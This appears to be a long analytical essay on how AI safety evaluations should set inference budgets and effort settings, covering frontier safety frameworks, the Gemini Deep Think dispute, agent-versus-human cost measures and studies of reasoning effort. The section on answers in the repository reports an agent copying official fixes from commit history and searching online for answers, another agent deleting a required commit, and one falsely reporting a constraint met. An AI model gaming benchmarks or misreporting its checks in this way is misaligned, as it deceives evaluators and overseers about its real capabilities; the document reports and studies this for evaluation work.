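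The limit implies a budget. Suppose a researcher costs $2,000 per working day and "within a factor of 5" allows up to five times that. Agents could then spend $10,000 to replace one day of one person's work. At $1 per million tokens, that buys 10 billion tokens, or 200 times a cap of 50 million. An agent that needed $50,000 to do the same work would not count, however good the work was. Anthropic's definition therefore excludes the most expensive configurations, but it still implies much larger budgets than tests usually allow.

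A second way to cross Anthropic's threshold has no cost limit. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise see, and research automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. A tester can't establish this from an agent's score alone, at any effort setting.

Anthropic has acknowledged problems with claims that a model lacks a capability. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) says an October 2024 review found that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult"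 and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

OpenAI's wording may change soon. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version in its entries from 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 text was probably still in force in early November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a November *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Techkoll item is weak evidence because it is AI-written and relies on the newspaper's headline and introduction, but it is a reason not to assume that no threshold has been crossed.

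### What a high budget costs

Suppose a test suite has 71 tasks, a little smaller than the set of 78 cyber tasks in one of AISI's analyses. If the agent gets five attempts at each task and may use 50 million tokens per attempt, the suite can consume up to

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens

or $17,750 at an assumed $1 per million. The same suite with a cap of 2.5 million tokens costs at most about $890. These are upper limits, because some attempts will finish early, and a real bill would depend on the mix of input and output tokens.

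| Cap per attempt | Attempts per task | Maximum tokens for 71 tasks | Maximum cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | 5 | 887.5 million | about $890 |
| 50 million | 5 | 17.75 billion | $17,750 |
| 50 million | 299 | 1.06 trillion | about $1.06 million |

A large developer can easily afford $17,750, but for an academic group it is a serious expense, almost half the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs. It still buys only $50 of tokens per attempt, while Brown's state could spend 200,000 times as much.

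The last row of the table shows the cost of ruling out rare successes. An agent with a 45% chance of success on a task would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures can't exclude that rate with the usual 95% confidence. Excluding a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts would care about a 1% success rate, but few testers would pay a million dollars to rule it out across a whole suite.

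A success on a small budget shows that the agent has the ability, so testers need the large budget only for the tasks it failed. If the agent solves 50 of the 71 tasks under the low cap, five attempts at the other 21 with 50 million tokens each cost at most $5,250, which brings the total to about $6,140 instead of $17,750. This works only for finding out what an agent can do. It would bias an estimate of how reliably the agent succeeds, because only the failed tasks would get another chance.

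### Is there a strongest configuration?

A tester can find the strongest configuration only if scores eventually stop rising with the budget, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores leveled off or fell beyond some number of tokens in every release period he examined, though that number generally grew over time. His curves average the best models at each budget, so they don't show where any particular model stops improving. He also relied heavily on benchmarks of exam questions, which may be weak evidence about long agent tasks.

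The case for testing the strongest configuration holds even if the score doesn't plateau. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. The tester can then report that the agent failed to show the ability on budgets up to a stated amount, which is true but weaker than saying the agent lacks the ability. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as the budget grows.

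AISI's data can help estimate in advance whether a token budget is far too small for a task. In its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled human needs. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. If a threshold concerns a week of work, an agent limited to 50 million tokens is almost certain to fail, so its failure shows practically nothing. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in those two domains.

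In practice, the highest effort setting may not be the strongest, since scores are sometimes lower at higher effort, as they were in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on Terminal-Bench. Testers who want the strongest configuration therefore have to search across effort levels, harnesses and numbers of attempts instead of just selecting "max".

When claiming that a model lacks a capability, evaluators should also count a task as solved if any configuration solves it, since an attacker or a developer could try them all. In the Terminal-Bench runs, high solved 76 tasks, and adding those that only xhigh solved raises the total to 81. Part of that gain may come from having a second attempt, but an attacker can make a second attempt too.

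The objection that an unlimited budget makes the test unbounded is correct, so the relevant actor's budget has to set the limit. The realistic high-compute use Brown has in mind depends on the threat. A criminal might spend a few thousand dollars and a state $10 million, while automated research might use a share of the company's own chips. OpenAI already accepts a version of this, writing in its framework that testers should adapt elicitation to the access they expect an attacker to have.

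Even a bounded test may be unaffordable at the largest budgets. A developer can then treat the threshold as crossed until it has evidence otherwise, as OpenAI has sometimes done. This is cautious, but if developers did it whenever a state could outspend the tester, they might have to treat nearly every capable model as having crossed the threshold. The threshold would then no longer help them decide which models need the stronger safeguards. The alternative is to estimate performance at $10 million from much cheaper runs. AISI is developing methods for this, but it still lists as an open question whether such estimates are possible.

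## The case for testing the configuration people will use

On a third view, testers should run a model the way its users will run it, at an effort setting and a price that those users will accept. This view applies to expected harms that depend on a great many people using AI agents, such as fraud, routine hacking and job losses. An attack that costs $10 million of computation may interest a state, but it won't become a common crime at that price.

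Suppose a fraudster earns an average of $2 from each person he writes to. He can profit from an agent that researches and writes a personal message for 20 cents, but not from one that needs $20 of computation per message, even if its messages are far more convincing. Similarly, an employer who pays a bookkeeper $200 a day has little reason to switch to an agent that charges $900 for a day's work. A test of the expensive configuration would correctly show what the agent can do, but using it to predict how many people would lose money or jobs would produce a large overestimate.

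Testing common configurations also leaves money for other checks. One run of the 71-task suite at 50 million tokens per attempt can cost as much as twenty runs capped at 2.5 million. A tester could use the twenty runs to try several harnesses or to test the model with the safeguards customers will face.

People may use a configuration other than the default. If a vendor sells a more powerful mode that some customers can afford, then on this view, testers must also run that mode.

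### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode for Google's Gemini models that uses far more computation per answer than the normal settings. Google announced a major upgrade to it in February 2026, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Subscribers to the Ultra plan could use it immediately, and selected researchers, engineers and businesses got early access through the API. Ultra cost $250 a month when Google released an earlier version of Deep Think, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). That price is high for a consumer product but far below a typical monthly wage in the United States.

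Thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reproduces Google's announcement, which gave scores of 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 48.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a rating of 3455 on the competitive programming site Codeforces. For comparison, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on its max setting.

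Google published no safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a model. He wrote that skipping one after such a jump "seems nuts". He also objected that disclosure becomes a disadvantage if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny and a company that publishes nothing does not.

Google had treated earlier versions differently. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is dated 1 August 2025, the day that version came out. According to the news site The Decoder, the card describes a full review under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google attributed to "exceptional differences" from earlier models. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it promised in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* to give Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers.

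Google corrected its first response to the criticism, saying, in thezvi's paraphrase, that the upgrade's added capability didn't technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that the company had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. thezvi was glad of the tests but found both the delay and the claim that they weren't required unacceptable.

Brown thought the critics were missing the point. He wrote that most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before developers could scale test-time compute effectively, and that on the hardest tests there is now a massive difference between GPT-5.2's results at low and extra-high effort. Anyone willing to build a harness that used even more inference, he said, could already get capabilities "far beyond Gemini 3 Deep Think". He wanted developers to test at larger budgets, for example with $1,000 of inference and a really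 good harness. If that were the norm, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't have changed the risk much, except by giving casual users a good harness.

thezvi replied with a dilemma. If Google's harness was no better than what outsiders could build, then Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a harness of that kind before releasing it. If it was appreciably better, it needed tests of its own. He added that much of the cost of using more inference lies in working out how to use it, so a product that does this for its customers gives a malicious user something new. This seems right, and it is a good argument for testing products as sold. A capability that takes a skilled engineer weeks to assemble isn't available to most people in the way that a menu option is.

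The new Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not on Gemini 3 Pro as the argument so far has assumed. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, about a week after the Deep Think upgrade, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The newer model scores 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. Of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the new Deep Think, 46 therefore separate the two underlying models, and only 7.5 separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from its own high-compute mode. Some of the 46 points may still come from longer thinking, because Google also changed the "high" setting. The newsletter item *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier* describes the new "high" as behaving like a lightweight Deep Think.

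The underlying model was unreleased, so no test of Gemini 3 Pro, at $1,000 or any other budget, could have covered it. Whether a runtime configuration needs its own assessment was therefore somewhat beside the point. For about a week, subscribers used a new model for which Google had published no safety results.

### Deep Think after counting its cost

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's Deep Think mode in five areas: weapons information (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and misalignment. In each area, Google's framework sets one or more critical capability levels and a lower alert threshold. Google also ran the cyber tests without Deep Think, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold. It concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached that threshold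 but had not reached any critical level.

The finding about cost appears only in the cyber section. Once Google accounted for inference costs, the model performed "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. Google adds that "even at high levels of inference" the results with Deep Think don't suggest a higher capability. A criminal with a limited budget would apparently do better using Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. A state with ample funds wouldn't gain from Deep Think either, provided that Google tested it with enough inference. The card gives no scores, token counts or prices for these comparisons, so nobody outside Google can check that.

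Google's view of cyber risk helps explain why cost was a factor. In its framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says this work focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. By that definition, an agent that costs as much as the hackers it replaces adds little risk, however capable it is.

thezvi summarizes the finding as if it covered danger in general, which goes further than the card does. For the other four areas Google reports results in Deep Think mode, with no adjustment for cost and no comparison with the ordinary mode. In machine learning research, the model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks scored relative to human experts, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The card doesn't specify the mode behind the 1.04, so the gain may mix a better model with a heavier configuration. On one task the model cut the running time of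 a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Whether it did so more cheaply than a human engineer would have is exactly what someone worried about affordable automation would want to know, and Google gives no cost for the run.

### An agent's cost as a share of a person's

To judge whether a result is affordable, a tester can divide the cost of the agent's attempt by what a person would charge for the same task. If an attempt costs $12 and a person would charge $240, this cost ratio is 5%. But agents often fail, and the buyer pays for the failures too. METR describes a measure by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass:

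cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

With a 50% chance of success, each success costs $24, or 10% of the human price. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognizing a failure costs nothing. If a person paid $120 an hour needs half an hour to check each attempt, an attempt costs $72 and a success costs $144, or 60% of the human price. Checking accounts for $60 of the $72, so cheaper tokens would do little to lower the total.

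In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argues that if the length of tasks agents can manage triples each year but the cost of those tasks grows even faster, agents are becoming less competitive with people even as their time horizons improve. He compares the result to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs its agents well past the point where scores level off. He instead used a METR chart of each model's time horizon against its maximum budget per task. For each model, he found the lowest cost on its curve per hour of work, measured by the time a human would need. These costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

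The hourly cost was much higher near the longest tasks a model could manage. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord also marked the start of each plateau, which he defined as the point where spending 10% more lengthened the horizon by only 1%. On both measures, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's, so their true costs could be several times lower.

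*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two reasons an agent's bill may rise. The agent may be doing larger tasks, or it may cost a larger share of what a person would be paid for the same work. Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks, worth $120 in wages, for $6 each, and a new model does eight-hour tasks, worth $960 in wages, for $48 each. The bill per task is eight times as large, but the share is still 5%, and progress of this kind can continue without making agents uncompetitive. If the new model needed $480 per task, its share would be 50%, and that share could double only once more before the agent cost as much as the person.

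Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs in its article use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

Redwood Research also published an analysis that does test it, using METR's data. For each run, it divides the cost of the model's tokens by the human cost of the task. On completed tasks close in length to a model's 50% time horizon, recent models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and this ratio showed no upward trend across successive frontier models. The analysis also computes an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set share of the human cost. That horizon doubled about every three months, whether the cap was 1/4 or 1/32 of the human cost.

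The two analyses produce very different costs for the same models. GPT-5's median cost on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, but by Ord's method a horizon in that range requires a budget of over $10. According to Redwood, the gap arises because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on much longer tasks also raise it. The budget has to cover those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon, in effect dividing the cost of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. Redwood estimates that this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

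Redwood seems to have the stronger argument about the cost of a typical success, though its own figure is probably too low, because the tasks that agents complete tend to be the cheap ones. Including failures noticeably raised the ratio of agent cost to human cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3. The prices are also rough, since the data don't separate input tokens from output tokens. Still, even if the true ratio were ten times as high, agents would cost 30% of what people do.

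This means that testing affordable configurations can be expensive. A week of a software engineer's work costs $4,800 at $120 an hour, and an employer could spend almost that much on an agent and still save money. At $1 per million tokens, $4,800 buys 4.8 billion tokens, or 96 times a cap of 50 million. An affordable budget is therefore much larger than most tests allow, at least for long tasks.

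### METR's expenditure horizon

A cost ratio works for tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Much research work is never complete in this sense. A program, for example, can always be made a little faster. For problems like this, Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR (2026) devised the expenditure horizon, the budget below which a buyer gets more improvement from an agent than from a person. Above that budget, the buyer gets more from a person.

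The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two. To measure the human effort involved, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken around 140 hours and reduced the time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from its code. METR settled on an estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

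METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record, and spent up to $10,000 on a single run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR timed their solutions again. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3% at METR's rate. METR estimates that the whole human effort on the speedrun cost $250,000, and concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on the speedrun.

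The figures depend heavily on the price of human progress, which METR admits is very uncertain:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Depending on the row, the same runs make Opus 4.8 competitive with a person for less than an hour's pay or for more than two weeks' pay. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 came from changes he would accept. He rejected some of the other changes because they were too closely fitted to the exact target.

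A sensible buyer would stop well before the expenditure horizon, because at that point the agent saves nothing. METR defines the saving as

max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

where s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x and s_H⁻¹ converts a score into what a human would have charged for it. If an agent found a 1% speedup for $500, for example, it would save $2,000 at METR's rate. It's natural to ask why the buyer wouldn't then run the agent again for another 1%. METR's answer is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, running it again adds little, while a person can continue with the harder ones.

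The experiment differs in two ways from what people will probably use. First, METR tested agents working alone, but a researcher who can afford an agent will probably work with it. METR expects that in some cases the pair would do much better than the agent alone, though it also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it. Second, the experiment left out the newest models. The Decoder points out that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out too late for the study, and that Anthropic claims Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which could lengthen its horizon.

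### When prices, defaults and users change

A result that is too expensive today may be cheap next year. o3 scored 87.5% on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in a very expensive configuration. Fourteen months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same set at 52 cents per task.

Testers can reply that they will repeat the tests as prices fall. Google's framework already tests on a fixed schedule and sets its alert thresholds low enough that if a model scores below them, its successor shouldn't pass the critical level before the next round. That safety margin would have to allow for cheaper inference as well as better models. This approach wouldn't help with a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't add safeguards after release.

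The distinction remains even as prices fall. METR quotes Gundlach and colleagues (2026), who find that any fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper while the best available performance continues to require more spending. At any given time, some results will be affordable to only a few users. Even a tester who cares only about ordinary users should want to see those results, because everyone may have the same capability a year or two later.

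Price cuts also help less than one might expect with tasks that an agent usually fails. Suppose that an attempt always costs 3% of the human price, and that the agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, with the success rate halving for each additional horizon of task length. The cost per success then equals the human price at about five horizons, where the agent succeeds 3% of the time. A tenfold price cut moves this point to about 8.4 horizons. Doubling the agent's time horizon at the old price helps more, moving the point to about ten of the original horizons. This assumes that identifying the rare successful attempt costs nothing. Similarly, METR's agents spent most of their money on NanoGPT on experiments, probably wastefully, but METR doesn't expect cheaper runs to change the expenditure horizons dramatically.

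Default settings are harder to defend as a basis for testing, because a vendor can change them at any time. VentureBeat described Gemini 3.1 Pro's three thinking levels as effectively turning it into a lightweight version of Deep Think. The model defaults to "high", so developers who never changed the setting got something close to what had recently been a premium mode. A vendor that tests only the default would have to repeat its assessment whenever it changed the default, but the framework's requirements, as Google interpreted them in February, might not call for that.

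The comparison with wages also assumes that the user could hire a person instead. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can't advertise for a virologist, so an agent that costs three times a virologist's salary may still be the cheapest option. A government planning a secret attack might pay extra for an agent because each additional employee could talk. The cost of hiring a person is a reasonable limit for job losses and most fraud, but it's far too low for these users.

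When the concern is automated AI research, the people who will use the model are the developer's own staff, so the configuration to test is the one they run. Applying the view consistently in this way weakens the objection that customers' settings do not show how a developer runs its own models, which may be with more computation than any product offers.

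## Whether more reasoning effort raises agent scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench score dropped when reasoning effort was raised from high to xhigh, though this may have been due to chance. If the drop was real, a developer that tests only at the top setting could underestimate its model. Otherwise, the top setting is still the best place to start for testers who want a model's strongest configuration.

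In most controlled comparisons, more reasoning effort raised an agent's score or left it about the same. But one model scored far worse with more effort, and on one benchmark much of the apparent improvement came from agents finding existing answers instead of solving the tasks.

### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun and colleagues varied the effort setting of eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four with public weights: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks, the AIME mathematics contest and the GPQA Diamond science questions, need only one model call per attempt. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, are agent benchmarks. The researchers found the max effort setting too expensive to test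 on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they tested those four only up to xhigh.

More effort helped fairly consistently on single questions. On AIME, Luna scored 76% at low effort and 97% at xhigh, while Sol had little room to improve and went from 97% to nearly 100%. The results on Terminal-Bench were less consistent. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved by six of the models, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 7 to 10 points on either side.

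| Model | Low | Medium | High | Top setting (xhigh or max) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 | 76 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 69 | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 53 | 63 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 78 | – | 81 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56 | – | 64 | 70 |
| Inkling | 31 | 29 | 36 | 37 |

Five of the six models did better at the top setting than at the low one, and Luna gained more than 20 points. Sol and Kimi K3 did best one level below the top. Inkling had its best score, 43%, with reasoning turned off.

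### Reversals and chance

Sol's eight losses and five gains between high and xhigh come from single runs, so Sun and colleagues call such losses "observed reversals" and don't claim that the higher setting made success less likely.

Two runs at the same setting can differ just as much. Suppose Sol has a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks and always gets the same result on the others. Two runs at high would then differ on about 13 tasks, the same number that changed between high and xhigh.

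The standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of tasks that changed. Here there were 5 gains and 8 losses, so the net change is −3 and the standard error is √13, or about 3.6, which is larger than the drop. If xhigh really were worse by this much, it would take about six runs at each setting for the drop to start to look convincing. Those runs would be expected to show about 30 gains and 48 losses, a net change of −18 with a standard error of √78, or about 8.8.

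Sun and colleagues checked whether reversals persist over repeated runs using DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks. Its makers had published four runs per task at each effort level. Sun and colleagues counted a task as lost only if a model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up in effort. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so the number it solved at least once fell from 90 to 85.

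A model that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it four times in a row with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so four straight failures are weak evidence that it can't solve the task. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occurred "at rates comparable to chance". Their data therefore neither establish nor rule out that higher effort made any model worse at particular tasks. The training methods that some developers have disclosed teach a model how much to write at each effort level, largely by penalizing length, but they don't guarantee that a longer attempt will succeed wherever a shorter one would.

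The DeepSWE runs do show quite clearly that effort helped on average. Sun and colleagues used them to estimate how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure:

| Model | Both attempts at low | Low, then xhigh | Both attempts at xhigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
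| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |

The paper's main advice is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest, xhigh, only after a failed check. On the four main benchmarks, this policy never did worse than a single xhigh run, but that was guaranteed because the researchers reconstructed it from existing runs and counted a success at either setting. When both policies get two attempts, running xhigh twice does better for all four models in the table, though for Sol it costs $6.04 per task instead of $3.80. The advice is good for a customer who can check the results and wants to save money, but xhigh is better for a tester who wants to know what the model can do.

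### More checking

Higher effort increases the number of model calls and changes what an agent does with them. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps of a sample of runs by type of activity. The largest change was in evaluation, which includes planning a check, running it and comparing the result with what the agent expected.

More checking didn't necessarily lead to more success. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. On the tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks cost money but didn't change the score in either group.

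An agent's check can also differ from the grader's. On a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, Sol's highest-effort run reported that its answer met a numerical constraint, but the grader found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. On a task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at max than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep. These are single runs, so they show that an agent can check more and still fail, but not how often this happens.

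### Answers in the repository

Some of Sol's extra activity at higher effort was looking for an existing answer. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix real problems in public software projects, and the original test environment can include the project's history, which contains the developers' own fix. Sol read the commit with the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

Sun and colleagues describe one of these tasks. With reasoning off, Sol fixed the bug from the description and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the repository's history, found the official fix and copied it over its own file. Before submitting, it ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs counted as solved.

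The researchers then built a corrected environment without the history and with network access only to approved package registries. Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked it. Its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It failed eight tasks that it had solved in the original environment and solved no new ones, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). The other seven models also scored lower in the corrected environment at their top effort settings.

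The correction lowered Sol's score at low effort much less, from 61.4% to 59.1%, so the leak had inflated the apparent benefit of effort as well as the top score. In this table, the gain is the score at the top setting minus the score at low. For GLM-5.2, which has no reasoning level below high, the score at high is subtracted instead.

| Model | Gain in original environment (points) | Gain in corrected environment (points) |
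| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 |

When agents can no longer reach the answers, the gain shrinks for all eight models, and the average gain falls from 26 points to 8. The individual rows are noisy, since one task out of 44 is worth 2.3 points and each task ran once. Restricting the network may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation. But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. A score that rises with effort therefore doesn't by itself show that effort made the model better at the work, because part of the rise may come from searching harder for answers that are within reach.

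### Large gains at higher effort

Leaks may not explain every gain, and some models improve a lot on other kinds of work. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at three reasoning budgets on 161 tasks that involve services such as email and calendars. Each agent tried each task three times, and its Pass^3 score counted the tasks it passed every time.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
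| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4 passed 93, 99 and 97 tasks at low, medium and high effort, and differences that small could easily be chance. Gemini went from 52 tasks at low to 90 at high, with nearly all of the gain between medium and high. It may have been stopping too early at low effort, where it made only 5.9 tool calls per run, compared with 11.6 at high and 12.5 for GPT-5.4 at low.

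Pass^3 makes such an improvement look larger than an ordinary success rate would. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing all three is p³. If all tasks were equally hard, Gemini's 23.6-point gain would correspond to a rise in the success rate per attempt from 69% to 82%, or about 14 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure will differ, but the gain would still be large.

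A July 2026 experiment also found that reasoning effort had a large effect on the reliability of coding agents. The agents built the same web application ninety times from one detailed specification. Raising effort from high to xhigh increased the share of runs that were perfect on the first try from 28% to 89%, and the agents needed about a fifth as many corrective prompts. The runs cost only 9% to 29% more.

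An average score would barely have shown the change, because frontier models were already close to the maximum of 42 points. A perfect run must meet all 14 criteria in the rubric. An agent that meets each one independently 91% of the time will produce a perfect run only 27% of the time, but at 99% per criterion this rises to 87%. Much of the trouble in the experiment came from one criterion, packaging the application to run in a container, which failed on the first try in 44% of all runs. More effort can apparently prevent oversights like this. However, the experiment covered only one application, and its ninety runs included several models, harnesses and prompts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

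### Where extra effort stops helping

A model that benefits from more effort may stop improving before the top setting. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four effort settings on benchmarks of customer service, software engineering and general tool use. Its success rate rose from 69.7% at low to 78.4% at high. Moving from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens and brought no measurable improvement. Of those extra tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 12% went to tasks that failed at high but succeeded at max. On tasks that both settings solved, max cost 1.62 times as much as high.

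In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored 8 points lower at max effort than at high effort on Terminal-Bench, but 18 points higher on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Both differences come from single runs per task, so the real contrast may be smaller, but a tester couldn't assume that max effort is useless on one benchmark because it didn't help on another.

Zeng and colleagues used a language model to mark unnecessary text in Kimi K3's reasoning at max effort, and it classed 66% of the reasoning as useful. They also tested deletion on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. Removing repetition and filler as the agent worked cut 41% of its reasoning, and it solved 89.5% of tasks, against 89.0% with nothing removed. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the rate to 73.0%. The model clearly needs to reason, but it could apparently do as well with much less text.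 The amount of reasoning also depends on the harness. At the same effort setting and on the same tasks, Kimi K3 produced over four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, so a result about effort from one harness may not hold in another.

Web research seems to benefit less from more reasoning effort. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, Mühlbacher (2026) reports his company's results on Deep Research Bench, which has more than 150 tasks such as finding datasets and verifying facts.

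| Model | Low | High | Cost per task, low to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |

Mühlbacher describes GPT-5's result as a "3-point accuracy penalty", but the drop is 1.5 points. No difference in the table exceeds 2 points, and he gives no error bars. If the 150 tasks were graded pass or fail, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points. He suggests that at high effort the models second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources, which is plausible but needs evidence from the runs. His company sells research agents that run on cheaper settings by default, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The table supports the weaker claim that these models gained little from higher effort,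 which cost at least 47% more per task.

Sun and colleagues cite a similar result from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because if effort had no effect, chance would produce a lower score in about half of the comparisons.

### Effort in research work

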